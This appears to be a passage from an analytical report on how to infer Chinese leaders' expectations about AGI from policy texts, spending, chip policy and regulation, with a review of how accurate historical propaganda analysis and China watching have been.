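Actions can mislead too, because the same purchase can have many motives and an announced sum may cover far more than AI. Local governments also spend partly to show loyalty, so some of their spending is an expensive form of *biaotai*. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe provinces and state-owned companies rushing to adopt DeepSeek's models despite heavy debts, partly because provincial leaders wanted to look competent. The same bodies had rushed to buy AI products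 after the 2017 plan. Such purchases show what local officials think Beijing wants, which is already clear from official phrases.

The useful question about each act is what the money buys, and whether someone who didn't expect AGI would buy it too.

### What the AI Plus targets measure

The best-known numbers in Chinese AI policy are the AI Plus targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), these are rates of use for AI agents and new-generation "smart terminals", such as internet-connected cars, AI-equipped phones and computers, robots, household gadgets and wearables. People often call them "AI adoption" targets, which sounds like a share of companies or of the economy. The targets don't specify whether the 70% is a share of people, households or devices. On a generous count,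 people replacing their old phones could account for much of the increase needed.

Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the State Council's numerical targets for AI Plus as aspirations that tell officials and companies where to direct their efforts. A month before the targets were published, Singer and Sheehan called AI Plus a "policy meme" that helps people across the system raise money for a shared goal. Liaoning province, for instance, responded by setting its own goal of an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

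The targets are therefore strong evidence that Beijing wants AI used widely, but almost no evidence of what it believes about AGI. Analysts who cite them as a sign that Beijing doesn't believe in AGI also tend to leave out the later clauses of the same document, which support research into new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

The clauses on employment are more revealing, because a leadership that expected AI to replace most workers soon would have to prepare for it. The State Council tells officials to use AI to assess risks to employment, to favour innovation that creates jobs, and to put agents into dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs. These limited preparations are modest evidence that, in August 2025, leaders did not expect AI to replace workers on a huge scale soon.

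### What "general AI" money buys

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is unusually clear evidence that parts of the Chinese state took human-level AI seriously early on. According to the Jamestown Foundation article, it opened in 2020 under the guidance of Beijing's city leadership, with backing from the science and education ministries and with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. This was two years before ChatGPT made the term "general artificial intelligence" fashionable. The institute's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people, which leaves little doubt about what "general" means here.

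But governments also fund research that they expect to take decades, such as nuclear fusion. A sponsor might fund an institute for basic research because it thinks AGI is possible but distant, or because it is unsure and wants to make a cheap bet. The sponsors in this case were a city and two ministries, not the Politburo.

The local programmes with "general AI" in their titles mostly fund more ordinary things. According to Heide, the measures that Beijing's city government issued in 2023 subsidise computing time for local developers of large models, through a partnership between Alibaba's cloud company and a city supercomputing centre, and borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. They also set up a data partnership with nine founding members, a data-trading platform and a crowdsourcing platform for labelling data. A city would have reason to fund all of this even if it only wanted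 its chatbot companies to thrive.

Some of the research items cover theories of reasoning, alternative routes to general AI, and "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what people intend. These items fit better than the subsidised computing with a belief that AGI is feasible, though a maker of ordinary chatbots would also want intent alignment so that its models follow instructions.

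Anhui's programme looks more like a campaign to attract businesses. The province had a three-year plan for general AI, and in December 2023 it co-hosted a national competition that drew more than 300 project teams. Winners could get financing and publicity, and some could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects to Anhui.

Shanghai's notice of April 2025 is closer to a research agenda. It divides the field into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The Jamestown article treats this as a sign that the Party now thought AGI was attainable, but gives no budget for the agenda. Without one, we can't tell whether Shanghai was paying for a serious attempt at AGI or renaming its existing robotics and brain research.

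The clearest figures come from a funding round in which China's industry ministry listed general AI as a focus. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the funded projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 advanced chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry was not funding an attempt to build AGI with computing power on the American scale, whatever it meant by general AI.

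### Chips and computing

The sums for chips are much larger. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies. We can learn more about the state's expectations from the terms on which it supports computing than from the totals.

In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Charles Sun of Yale writes that the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% discount when officials compare bids, and that subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. These measures push companies towards chips that are still behind the best American ones. If China's leaders expected AGI within two or three years and thought the first to build it would win everything, they should want the best chips immediately from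 any seller. They would accept weaker chips for now if they expected a long contest or mainly wanted independence from the United States.

When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, Xi "was not exactly jubilant", according to Arcesati, who describes an emerging compromise in which companies may use foreign chips for more advanced tasks while Huawei and others catch up. This response is also hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is both near and decisive. However, Washington could withdraw its permission at any time, so even leaders in a hurry to develop AGI would have reason to protect Chinese suppliers.

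### Rules that mention loss of control

Regulators have gone beyond the warnings in the 2024 and 2025 safety frameworks. In May 2026, according to The Straits Times, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, and call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

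These guidelines are better evidence of concern than a speech, because companies have to act on them. But an agent that deletes a company's files is also out of control, so a regulator could want these safeguards without having thought about superintelligence.

Emergency plans are similarly limited as evidence of what officials believe. Governments plan for many disasters they consider unlikely, so the AI provisions in the national emergency plan show that officials think AI could cause an emergency, but not how likely they think one is.

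Chinese regulators have accepted delays to AI products in order to control information. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before releasing it to the public. If a regulator held back a leading Chinese model for as long because it might escape human control, that would be much stronger evidence of fear than publishing another framework.

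### The missing central project

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a June 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", that there was little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he writes that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

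American companies could exaggerate a Chinese AGI project for profit even if one existed, so their motives don't settle whether it does. The lack of any sign of such a project is the stronger part of the argument. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that the state's much-advertised "AI megaproject" was worth only $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, noting that Xi praises the mobilisation that built China's first nuclear weapons and satellite but had not organised anything similar for AGI.

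This absence is stronger evidence if outsiders would be likely to notice a project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests tracking Chinese efforts through data centres' electricity use, smuggled chips, and lists of the most important organisations and researchers. An enormous training cluster would probably leave such traces, though an academic reading policy documents might not see them. A few hundred people working on brain-inspired AI would leave far fewer traces.

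Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he had no visibility into China's defence sector, according to the English translator of Rong and Hu's essay. This is a serious limitation, since the armed forces would be an obvious place for a secret project. The article he wrote with Kristy Loke for The Wire China three months later omits this caveat. It reports "no signs" of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI, but the original Manhattan Project also left few public signs.

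But the fact that outsiders can't see everything isn't evidence that a project exists. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany turned out to be far from building one.

A central project is also a poor test of belief, because a government can act on AGI without such a project. The Wire China article itself reports that the Biden administration's export controls on chips were partly an attempt to secure an American lead in AGI. The administration had no Manhattan Project for AGI because private companies were paying for the work. Chinese companies had much less money in early 2025, so leaders in Beijing who expected AGI soon would have had more reason than Washington to fund the work. The absence of a central project in China is therefore some evidence that its leaders did not expect AGI soon, but weaker evidence than the Manhattan comparison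 suggests.

### The case that China is pursuing AGI in other ways

A CSET article argues that China is pursuing both practical AI and AGI, and that it "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". The article replies to commentators who praise China for practical AI and criticise America for chasing AGI. It says China is backing several routes to AGI at once, including large models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired systems, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world.

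Several leading Chinese scientists think AGI is most likely to emerge from embodied AI, meaning machines that constantly encounter the real world, because this gives them limitless data and lets them learn on their own. If they are right, putting AI into factories and streets is also research towards AGI, so adoption and AGI are not the separate goals they are usually taken to be. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) presents Wuhan as a springboard for this alternative route, which top state-funded institutes are exploring.

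CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 instead of plans. It found that most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. It concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

CSET's work shows the risk of looking only for an American-style project. Someone who searches for one giant cluster will miss a state that spreads its money over ten kinds of research. The AI Plus document's support for "multi-path technology exploration" is consistent with that approach.

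The weakness is that almost anything can count as a step towards AGI. If a delivery robot in Wuhan counts, China would seem to be pursuing AGI even if its leaders had never heard of it. Papers also reflect what scientists find interesting and can get funded, which may differ from what leaders expect. The evidence supports the claim that Chinese state bodies think AGI is feasible enough to study, but not that they think it is near. A range of early-stage projects might even suggest that they think it is far off.

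### Disbelief or a shortage of chips

Chinese spending on the most advanced models has been low by American standards. Alibaba's commitment in early 2025, a record for a private Chinese company, was about $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. This gap may mean that China's leaders doubt AGI is near, but they might be unable to close it even if they expected AGI soon, because American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

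ChinaTalk's two debaters disagree about why China has not built giant AI clusters. The Believer says that it would if it had the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that they sit in small data centres, many of them underused. On this view, the obstacle is a lack of belief in AGI.

The Skeptic's numbers are striking, but the scattering has another explanation. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without regard for demand or the electricity supply. State bodies also tend to keep their own servers, and only about 28% of Chinese computing uses the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. This waste could have happened whatever the Politburo thought of AGI. The Skeptic's observation is also out of date,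 since by September 2026 Zhipu was using a cluster of that size.

The timing of low spending helps show whether it reflected a lack of belief in transformative AI or a shortage of American chips. A shortage can't explain low spending before the US export controls of October 2022. Singer and Sheehan think China's leaders at that time understood AI mainly through applications such as facial recognition, so low spending in those years probably reflected a lack of belief. The shortage grew gradually after the controls. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules, including the H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Further restrictions followed in 2023 and 2024, which makes low spending harder to interpret from then on.

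A chip shortage makes low spending weaker evidence that China's leaders don't expect AGI soon. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the leaders expect AGI soon, and a 95% chance that they would spend little if they didn't. If chips were plentiful, there might be a 20% chance that leaders who expected AGI would still spend little, so low spending would lower the analyst's estimate from 30% to about 8%. If chips are scarce and that 20% chance is instead 80%, low spending lowers the estimate only to about 27%.

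CSET's research suggests a third possibility, that the leaders believe in AGI but prefer routes to it that need fewer chips. The table therefore includes some observations that don't depend on training ever larger models.

| What to observe | If leaders doubt that AGI is near | If they expect it soon but lack chips |
|---|---|---|
| Where additional chips go | To many provinces, companies and everyday services | To a few clusters for training the best models |
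| Response to an offer of better foreign chips | Buy some, and protect domestic makers | Buy as many as possible while the offer lasts |
| Leading researchers | Remain in competing companies and universities | Move into one or two teams, under state direction |
| The best Chinese models | Companies may publish them freely | The state restricts their release |
| Planning for jobs and emergencies | Gradual | Urgent, since it needs hardly any chips |

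The last three rows matter most, because a shortage of chips can't explain inaction there. The evidence on researchers so far mostly favours doubt that leaders expect AGI. Ben Murphy of CSET points out in the DigiChina forum that the 2026 plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes and partners in state-funded projects, which is the opposite of gathering researchers into one team. But Singer and Sheehan report that officials told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, and that some of its staff surrendered their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. These measures, like the reported advice against travelling to the United States, show that officials value these people, but not that they expect AGI.

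The table row on publishing models may soon become informative. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues in 2026 that the government wasn't pushing them to close their models, but press reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. By imposing such restrictions, Beijing would give up some of the influence that China gains from open models. That would make it more likely that its leaders believe AI can give a decisive advantage, though fear of cyberattacks could also explain the restrictions.

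Another argument starts from Beijing's calm. Rinehart reports that at an event in Washington, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked why America's lead in AI hadn't been more destabilising, since Xi ought to find it nearly intolerable if he believed what the American laboratories were saying. Rinehart takes the question as a sign of how differently the two countries think about AI. But a leader who believed the laboratories and couldn't get enough chips would have few visible options beyond what China is already doing.

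### Policy that moves between control and growth

The meaning of a rule or a subsidy also depends on when officials issued it. Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods and argue that Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong.

| Period | China's view of its position | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, with growth of around 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
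| 2020 to late 2022 | Caught up in important areas, with a strong rebound in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softer rules, help for developers |
| From early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek, but still with a weak economy | Wider use of AI, with some signs of tighter control |

The best example of the shift is the regulation of generative AI. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which was practically impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was much milder. An analyst who read only the April draft would have thought that Beijing was willing to do serious damage to its chatbot industry. The state's main economic planning agency signed the final version second,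 ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures is one measure of influence in Chinese government.

Four periods are a small sample, and they don't fit the theory perfectly. Singer and Sheehan argue that technological confidence and economic strength moved together until 2025, but in the first period growth was healthy while China still saw itself as behind in technology. They also admit that the present combination makes policy harder to predict.

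Their account still affects how to read a single document. A lenient rule from 2023 may reflect fear of falling behind rather than indifference to danger, and a strict rule from 2026 may reflect confidence rather than new fear of AI. Beliefs are easier to detect in texts that go against the policy trend of their time, such as the safety framework of September 2024, which includes a loss-of-control scenario. Regulators published it while policy still favoured growth and China was trying to catch up, so the usual swing towards control doesn't explain it.

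## How well reading methods have performed

The best test of whether outsiders can infer leaders' private expectations from public texts comes from the Second World War. Analysts at the American Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service monitored German radio and reported what they thought Nazi leaders were planning, expecting and worrying about. The Allies later captured German records, including the diaries of propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, checked the reports against these records and published the results in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959).

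George concluded that 81% of the analysts' inferences were right, according to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo on the history of propaganda analysis. But he scored only the inferences he could check, according to *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, the CIA's review of his book. He was also grading former colleagues. And 81% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. If German policy stayed the same in four weeks out of five, someone who always predicted no change would have been right 80% of the time.

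George's 20 case studies are more informative than the percentage. In one, from 1943, German propaganda was promising retaliation against Britain with a new weapon. British analysts reasoned that Goebbels would not deliberately deceive Germans about an increase in Germany's power, so the weapon was probably real. They also thought he would avoid promising it too early, and allowed for at most three months of advance publicity. From this they inferred that German leaders expected to use the weapon in early 1944. The first flying bombs didn't hit London until that June, but this doesn't disprove the inference, because German leaders may have wrongly expected to be ready earlier.

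The American analysts did worse than the British on this question. They also did badly before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942. Nobody had told them to look for signs that Germany was worried about the region, so they kept looking for German fears of an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

The American analysts seem to have predicted relatively few major actions in advance. One reason George discusses is that a government planning a surprise action may skip the propaganda that would normally prepare people for it. The analysts were more useful once an action had begun, when they could work out its objectives.

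According to George, the analysts also worked backwards from a broadcast to the propaganda goal behind it, and then asked which policy, expectation or change in circumstances would best explain that goal. This required detailed knowledge of how German media had behaved before. Harold Graves, who organised the service, explained the idea to Congress in 1944 with the example of a boy who is asked whether he won a fight. If he replies that the other boy didn't fight fair, he must have lost. Similarly, atrocity stories on German radio might mean that the war was going badly for Germany. According to the CIA memo, congressmen would have accepted the inference about the boy more readily than the one about Germany, because they were familiar with boys but not with German radio's record.

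The analysts had started by counting. Graves recalled having no idea how to begin until somebody suggested that a scientific analyst should classify and quantify. The analysts soon found they could spot patterns without the counts, and dropped a complex coding system that the psychologist Jerome Bruner and others had built for them. Terrazas (2021) reports in *Propanal*, a history of the subject written at a US Army college, that George considered qualitative inference the stronger form. The reviewer thought the more important question was how best to combine the two approaches.

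### Reading China in the Cold War

By 1988 nobody had published a comparable study of the monitors who covered other countries. The evidence on China therefore consists of individual cases, mostly from people who practised the method.

The most famous success is the early detection of the Sino-Soviet split. On 30 April 1952, during the Korean War, the CIA's broadcast monitors and document translators published a joint study of what propaganda showed about relations between Beijing and Moscow. They found that Soviet and Chinese media differed on Soviet aid to China's war effort and on China's status in the communist world. The translators published a longer study in 1953. Moscow withdrew its advisers from China in 1960, and the quarrel soon became public, though many people had regarded the earlier analysis as guesswork.

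The monitors were right about the direction, though anyone who had acted in 1953 as if the alliance were over would have been wrong for years. Analysts could compare accounts of the same events from two governments that were supposed to agree, so they didn't have to guess what a single text left out. The method often lacks this advantage.

The CIA later set up a group to study the split. Its members were experts on the region, often with recent experience there, but ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA* argues that how the group operated mattered more than who was in it. The CIA let it work more like a university department than a normal intelligence office. That explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from one successful group which of its features made it successful.

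On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the monitors inferred from an unusual propaganda campaign that the force numbered 100,000 or more. Other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". Terrazas calls the monitors' estimate fairly accurate. It was a real forecast, because they wrote it down before they knew the force's actual size.

Two Chinese warnings from the 1970s show how a file of old statements helps in judging a new one. In 1971 China's foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft entering Chinese airspace. China had not retaliated after any of the previous 495. A simple rule for estimating the chance of retaliation adds two imaginary cases to the record, one with retaliation and one without, which gives 1 in 497, or about 0.2%. In December 1978 China's warnings to Vietnam contained threats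 that, according to the files, Beijing had not used since it attacked India in 1962. Applied to that one precedent, the same rule gives a two in three chance of an attack, and China invaded Vietnam two months later.

The second figure is not very reliable because it depends on a single earlier war. But both warnings sounded fierce, and an analyst without the files would have had trouble telling them apart.

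*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), by Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, examined a longer series of crises. They found that Beijing used a graded series of official protests, authoritative press commentary and leaders' statements before it used force in Korea, against India, on the Soviet border in 1969 and in Vietnam. If a dispute continued, the statements came from higher authorities and the hints of force became explicit.

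Godwin and Miller also included crises in which China issued warnings but stopped short of war, such as its response to American escalation in Vietnam in the 1960s. It is harder to judge whether China meant these warnings, because it was threatening to use force unless the other side backed down, and a warning that worked looks the same in the record as an empty one. The study is therefore good evidence that China usually warns before it fights, but weaker evidence about how often it fights after a warning.

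In these crises Beijing also wanted foreigners to understand it, because a threat is useless if the enemy can't understand it. China's leaders have no similar reason to make their expectations about AGI clear to outsiders.

### Misses and doubts

Many people inside the CIA didn't trust the monitors. Its Office of Current Intelligence accepted conclusions about the propaganda itself but called anything beyond that "dangerous" and "hazardous". The monitors' reports eventually carried a warning that readers should test inferences drawn solely from propaganda against other evidence. An internal assessment claimed that the method would have predicted Yugoslavia's break with Moscow, perhaps several weeks early, and possibly the Berlin blockade. This is weak evidence that the method could predict events, because the assessors already knew about both when they went back to the texts.

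Solin described the state of the craft in 1975 in *The Art of China Watching*, an article for the CIA's in-house journal. The journal's editor introduced the article as unusually self-deprecating and noted that the title used the word "art", not "science". Solin thought subtle changes in the propaganda line were often extremely significant. But the Party's official newspaper had been known to print two articles on the same subject in one issue, "expressing diametrically opposed views".

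Wang cites this remark as a sign that the media became less consistent after China's Reform and Opening. But those reforms began in 1978, three years after Solin wrote, so the newspaper could contradict itself even under Mao. Wang also argues that propaganda has become a clearer signal under Xi, partly because his control is tighter. That may be true, but the Mao period suggests that a tightly controlled press can still send mixed messages.

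Other misses come from texts that were clear. *China Watching in the 'New Era'* (Parton 2022), a guide by a former British diplomat, describes one success and two warnings. In 2011 the Central Committee published a decision on culture that stressed ideology, popularising Marxism and putting socialist values into education. Parton thinks that anyone who read it should have expected the tighter controls of the following decade. But officials announced a property tax several times over ten years and made little progress on it. In 2013 the Party promised the market a bigger role in allocating resources. An analyst who noticed the change of wording read the text correctly, but would have been wrong to expect the Party to give up its economic power.

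A possible explanation for the difference is that the 2011 decision gave the Party more power, while the property tax and the market reforms threatened people who already had power. Three examples can't establish this, and Parton chose them with hindsight.

Reading absences has a mixed record too. Nur Bekri, a contender for high office, was missing from the list of delegates to the 2017 Party congress. He was indeed in trouble, and prosecutors later charged him with corruption. When Li Zhanshu, one of the seven most senior leaders, missed important meetings for two weeks, observers speculated that he too had fallen, but he served out his term. Parton notes that seven men of their age could hardly all stay healthy for five years. Nur Bekri's absence was stronger evidence of trouble because a senior politician is rarely left off a delegate list by accident, whereas illness is common.

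Before the Allied landings in Italy during World War II, the US Army monitored German radio for any hint that Germany expected them. It found none, and the troops met light resistance. This fits the inference that the Germans didn't know about the landings, but they could also have known and kept quiet.

Jessica Batke and Oliver Melton made a more general criticism in an essay for the online magazine ChinaFile just before the 2017 congress. They asked why writers on Chinese politics keep claiming to know more than they do, and objected to confident writing about elite politics that rested on very little evidence. Wang lists the essay among the rigorous criticisms of analysts who overstate incomplete information and ignore longer trends.

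Their criticism applies strongly to stories about factions, which can be made to fit almost any event. An analyst can read Xi's promotion of an ally as a sign of strength and his promotion of a rival as a way to buy the rival off. Anyone who tells such a story should be able to name a promotion that would count against it. Some readers make the same mistake with AGI. They treat official talk of it as evidence of belief and official silence as evidence of secrecy, so no document could change their minds.

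### A quantitative method

In 2018 the economists Weifeng Zhong and Julian TszKin Chan introduced the Policy Change Index, which uses machine learning to look for changes in what *People's Daily* treats as important. It relies on the assumption that the editors put stories on the front page when the leadership wants officials to notice them.

For each quarter, Zhong and Chan train a program on articles from the previous five years to guess from an article's text whether it appeared on the front page. They then test it on other articles from those five years and on articles from the new quarter. They score each test with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the program finds most of the front-page articles without raising many false alarms. The index is the difference between the two scores.

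Suppose the program scores 0.70 on the old articles and 0.68 on the new ones. The gap is only 0.02, so the editors are choosing front-page articles much as they did before. If the second score drops to 0.50, the gap is 0.20. The old pattern no longer predicts well which articles make the front page, which suggests that priorities have changed.

Zhong and Chan ran this procedure on articles going back to the early years of the People's Republic. The index rose around the start of several major policy changes, including the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the economic reforms of 1978 and a slowdown in reform in 2005. Unlike the wartime word counts, the procedure doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which words matter.

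Back-testing is an easier test than forecasting. Zhong and Chan knew when the big changes had happened, there were only a handful, and a rise in the index at almost any time since 1951 would be close to something important. An epidemic or a redesign of the front page could also make the program's guesses worse. Even when a real change raises the index, the index doesn't show what changed, so someone still has to read the articles the program got wrong.

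The index is of little use for questions about AGI. AI is a small part of what *People's Daily* covers, so the leadership could completely change its view of AGI without moving the index much. If front-page coverage of AI surged, the index could help show that AI had become a priority, but editors would have the same reason to print those articles whether the leaders expected AGI or wanted better factories.

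### Scoring claims about AI

Few analysts of Chinese AI policy make predictions that can be scored. Such a prediction needs a deadline, an observable result and a probability, for example a 60% chance that a State Council document will mention loss of control over AI by the end of 2027. Most published claims have at most one of the three, and it is often unclear what would have proved them wrong.

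Heide argued in 2023, a few weeks after the Politburo's clause on general AI, that Beijing's policy interest in the subject was growing. The term "general AI" then disappeared from the leadership's main AI texts of 2025 and returned in the five-year plan of March 2026. The claim was right about the direction, but it earns only a weak pass because it had no deadline and would have been hard to refute.

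Heide also saw a "clear policy shift" towards the approaches of OpenAI and DeepMind, which was only about half right. Official support for large models did grow, but the state put much of its effort into applications and continued to fund other routes to general AI. Heide was most accurate about computing power. The Beijing city government had described its need for computing as "urgent", and Heide inferred that American export controls were already hindering Chinese policy. Liang Wenfeng complained about the chip bans in 2024, and Lin Junyang was still describing a large gap in computing power in January 2026. We can be fairly confident in this assessment, partly because a chip shortage is much easier to check than an interest in general AI.

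Scott Singer took the concrete directives from the April 2025 Politburo session as a sign that regulation was imminent. That prediction did reasonably well. Regulators updated their safety framework later that year and issued guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. But "imminent" could mean three months or thirteen. Chinese regulators had also been issuing AI rules regularly since 2021, so someone who hadn't read the session's readout could have made the same prediction.

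Matt Sheehan's work is harder to score because he mainly explained rules that already existed. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he traced several of them back through ministries, scholars, companies and the press. Rules on recommendation algorithms, for instance, grew partly out of *People's Daily* commentaries in 2017 that attacked a popular news app. Regulators writing the rules for deepfakes used the term "deep synthesis", which the technology company Tencent had promoted as a more neutral name.

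Sheehan's work shows convincingly that ideas from experts and companies can end up in binding rules. It doesn't show how often they do, because it starts from rules that were adopted. To test the method, a researcher would have to list the proposals circulating in one year, predict which would become policy, and check a few years later. The warnings about loss of control are a promising example, since they appeared in a regulator's technical framework in 2024, almost two years before Xi used the idea in a speech on AI, but we chose that example in hindsight too.

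The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 was much more specific. In its account of mid-2026, China recognises the importance of AGI. Xi commits fully to a big push that he had previously avoided and begins to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share their discoveries, and the best researchers start to join a single group. China builds a huge new data centre beside a nuclear power station and sends most new chips there. The group uses almost half of China's AI computing power.

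As far as outsiders can tell, none of this had happened by December 2026. The new five-year plan gave companies more freedom to choose their technical routes. DeepSeek and Zhipu were raising money separately, and the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government wasn't pressing them to keep their models closed. The prediction about policy therefore failed, and we can be quite confident of this because a merger of the leading laboratories would be hard to hide. Kokotajlo and colleagues had offered one detailed scenario and did not expect every part to come true, so missing a date is less damaging than it would be for a plain forecast.

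We can't score the scenario's claim that China would "wake up". The leadership said more about general AI and loss of control in 2026 than it had before, and *Qiushi*'s November article went further. Xi may have woken up when the scenario predicted but chosen to do something other than nationalise the laboratories. Because the belief and the policy arrive together in the scenario, readers can easily assume that if the policy didn't come, the belief didn't either.

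A correct forecast doesn't prove that the reasoning was good. The Jamestown Foundation's article predicted the five-year plan's clause on general AI, but partly by mistaking general-purpose models for AGI.

### Which practices have earned trust

George tested the wartime analysts' methods as a whole, so we can't attribute his 81% to any single practice. We ordered the practices below by judgement, considering how many cases support each one and whether anyone committed to an answer beforehand.

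| Practice | Evidence | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a text with a long, complete file of earlier ones | George's study; the warnings of 1971 and 1978 | Strongest |
| Grade statements by authority and watch whether they rise | Wartime practice; Godwin and Miller's crises | Strong for military warnings |
| Compare sources that are supposed to agree | The Sino-Soviet split | One major success, years early |
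| Trace ideas from experts and ministries into rules | Sheehan's case histories | Good at explaining, untested at predicting |
| Measure changes in front-page priorities | Policy Change Index | Back-tested only |
| Infer from absences | Nur Bekri, Li Zhanshu, the landings in Italy | Mixed |
| Count chosen words | Wartime coding systems | Tried and dropped |

The first two practices complement each other, because a file of old statements is more useful if it records who made them. Hans Speier, who led the wartime German section, required analysts to separate levels of authority. The CIA memo says that analysts who used only propaganda often drew better conclusions from the media than colleagues with access to every kind of intelligence. It gives no figures, and its author was proposing new projects for the same office.

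Other advice is sensible but has almost no track record. Parton recommends reading the section of a speech that admits to problems, because it usually reveals more than the section on achievements. Parton also suggests comparing the Chinese and English versions, and checking whether an apparently new phrase already appeared in last year's report. Checking last year's report is a small version of keeping a file, so some of the evidence for keeping a file supports it too. Mokry's study shows that official translations often change the meaning, but nobody seems to have tested whether analysts who compare the versions make better predictions.

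A RAND study from the early Cold War recommended keeping propaganda analysts apart from political analysts, so that their conclusions would count as independent evidence. This advice is also untested, but it is worth trying on AI because much of the debate takes place among people who read one another's newsletters. An editor could give the April 2025 readout and its predecessors to three China specialists who don't follow the AGI debate, and ask each of them what was new.

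### From predicting policy to inferring belief

George's study shows that outsiders can sometimes infer beliefs as well as policies. His cases included inferences about what German leaders expected of an Allied second front, which he could check against the captured records. But Goebbels spoke to the public constantly about a war that changed every week. If he expected a new weapon within three months, he had to start preparing people for it. A Chinese leader who expects AGI in 2032 doesn't have to prepare the public yet.

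Most of the successes with China concerned events that anyone could eventually see, such as an invasion or a broken alliance. The analyst who compared the warnings of 1978 with those of 1962 didn't need to know why China's leaders wanted to attack Vietnam, or whether they thought it would go well.

In George's model, the content of a broadcast reflects a propaganda technique, which serves a propaganda goal, which serves a policy, which rests on the leaders' expectations. Inferring the policy from the content takes three steps, and inferring the expectations takes a fourth. If each of the first three steps is 90% reliable, all three hold about 73% of the time. If the fourth is equally reliable, the whole chain holds about 66% of the time. For AGI the fourth step is much less reliable, because leaders with very different expectations could all approve the same plan. If it is only 50% reliable,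 the chain holds about 36% of the time.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a good record of predicting policy is only weak evidence that a method can infer beliefs. The evidence is strongest where a belief would force an early change in policy, which beliefs about AGI timelines mostly would not. After the Politburo's statement in April 2023, a careful reader with good records of earlier plans might well have predicted that general AI would appear in the next five-year plan. That reader could have been right without knowing whether any member of the Politburo expected anyone to build it.
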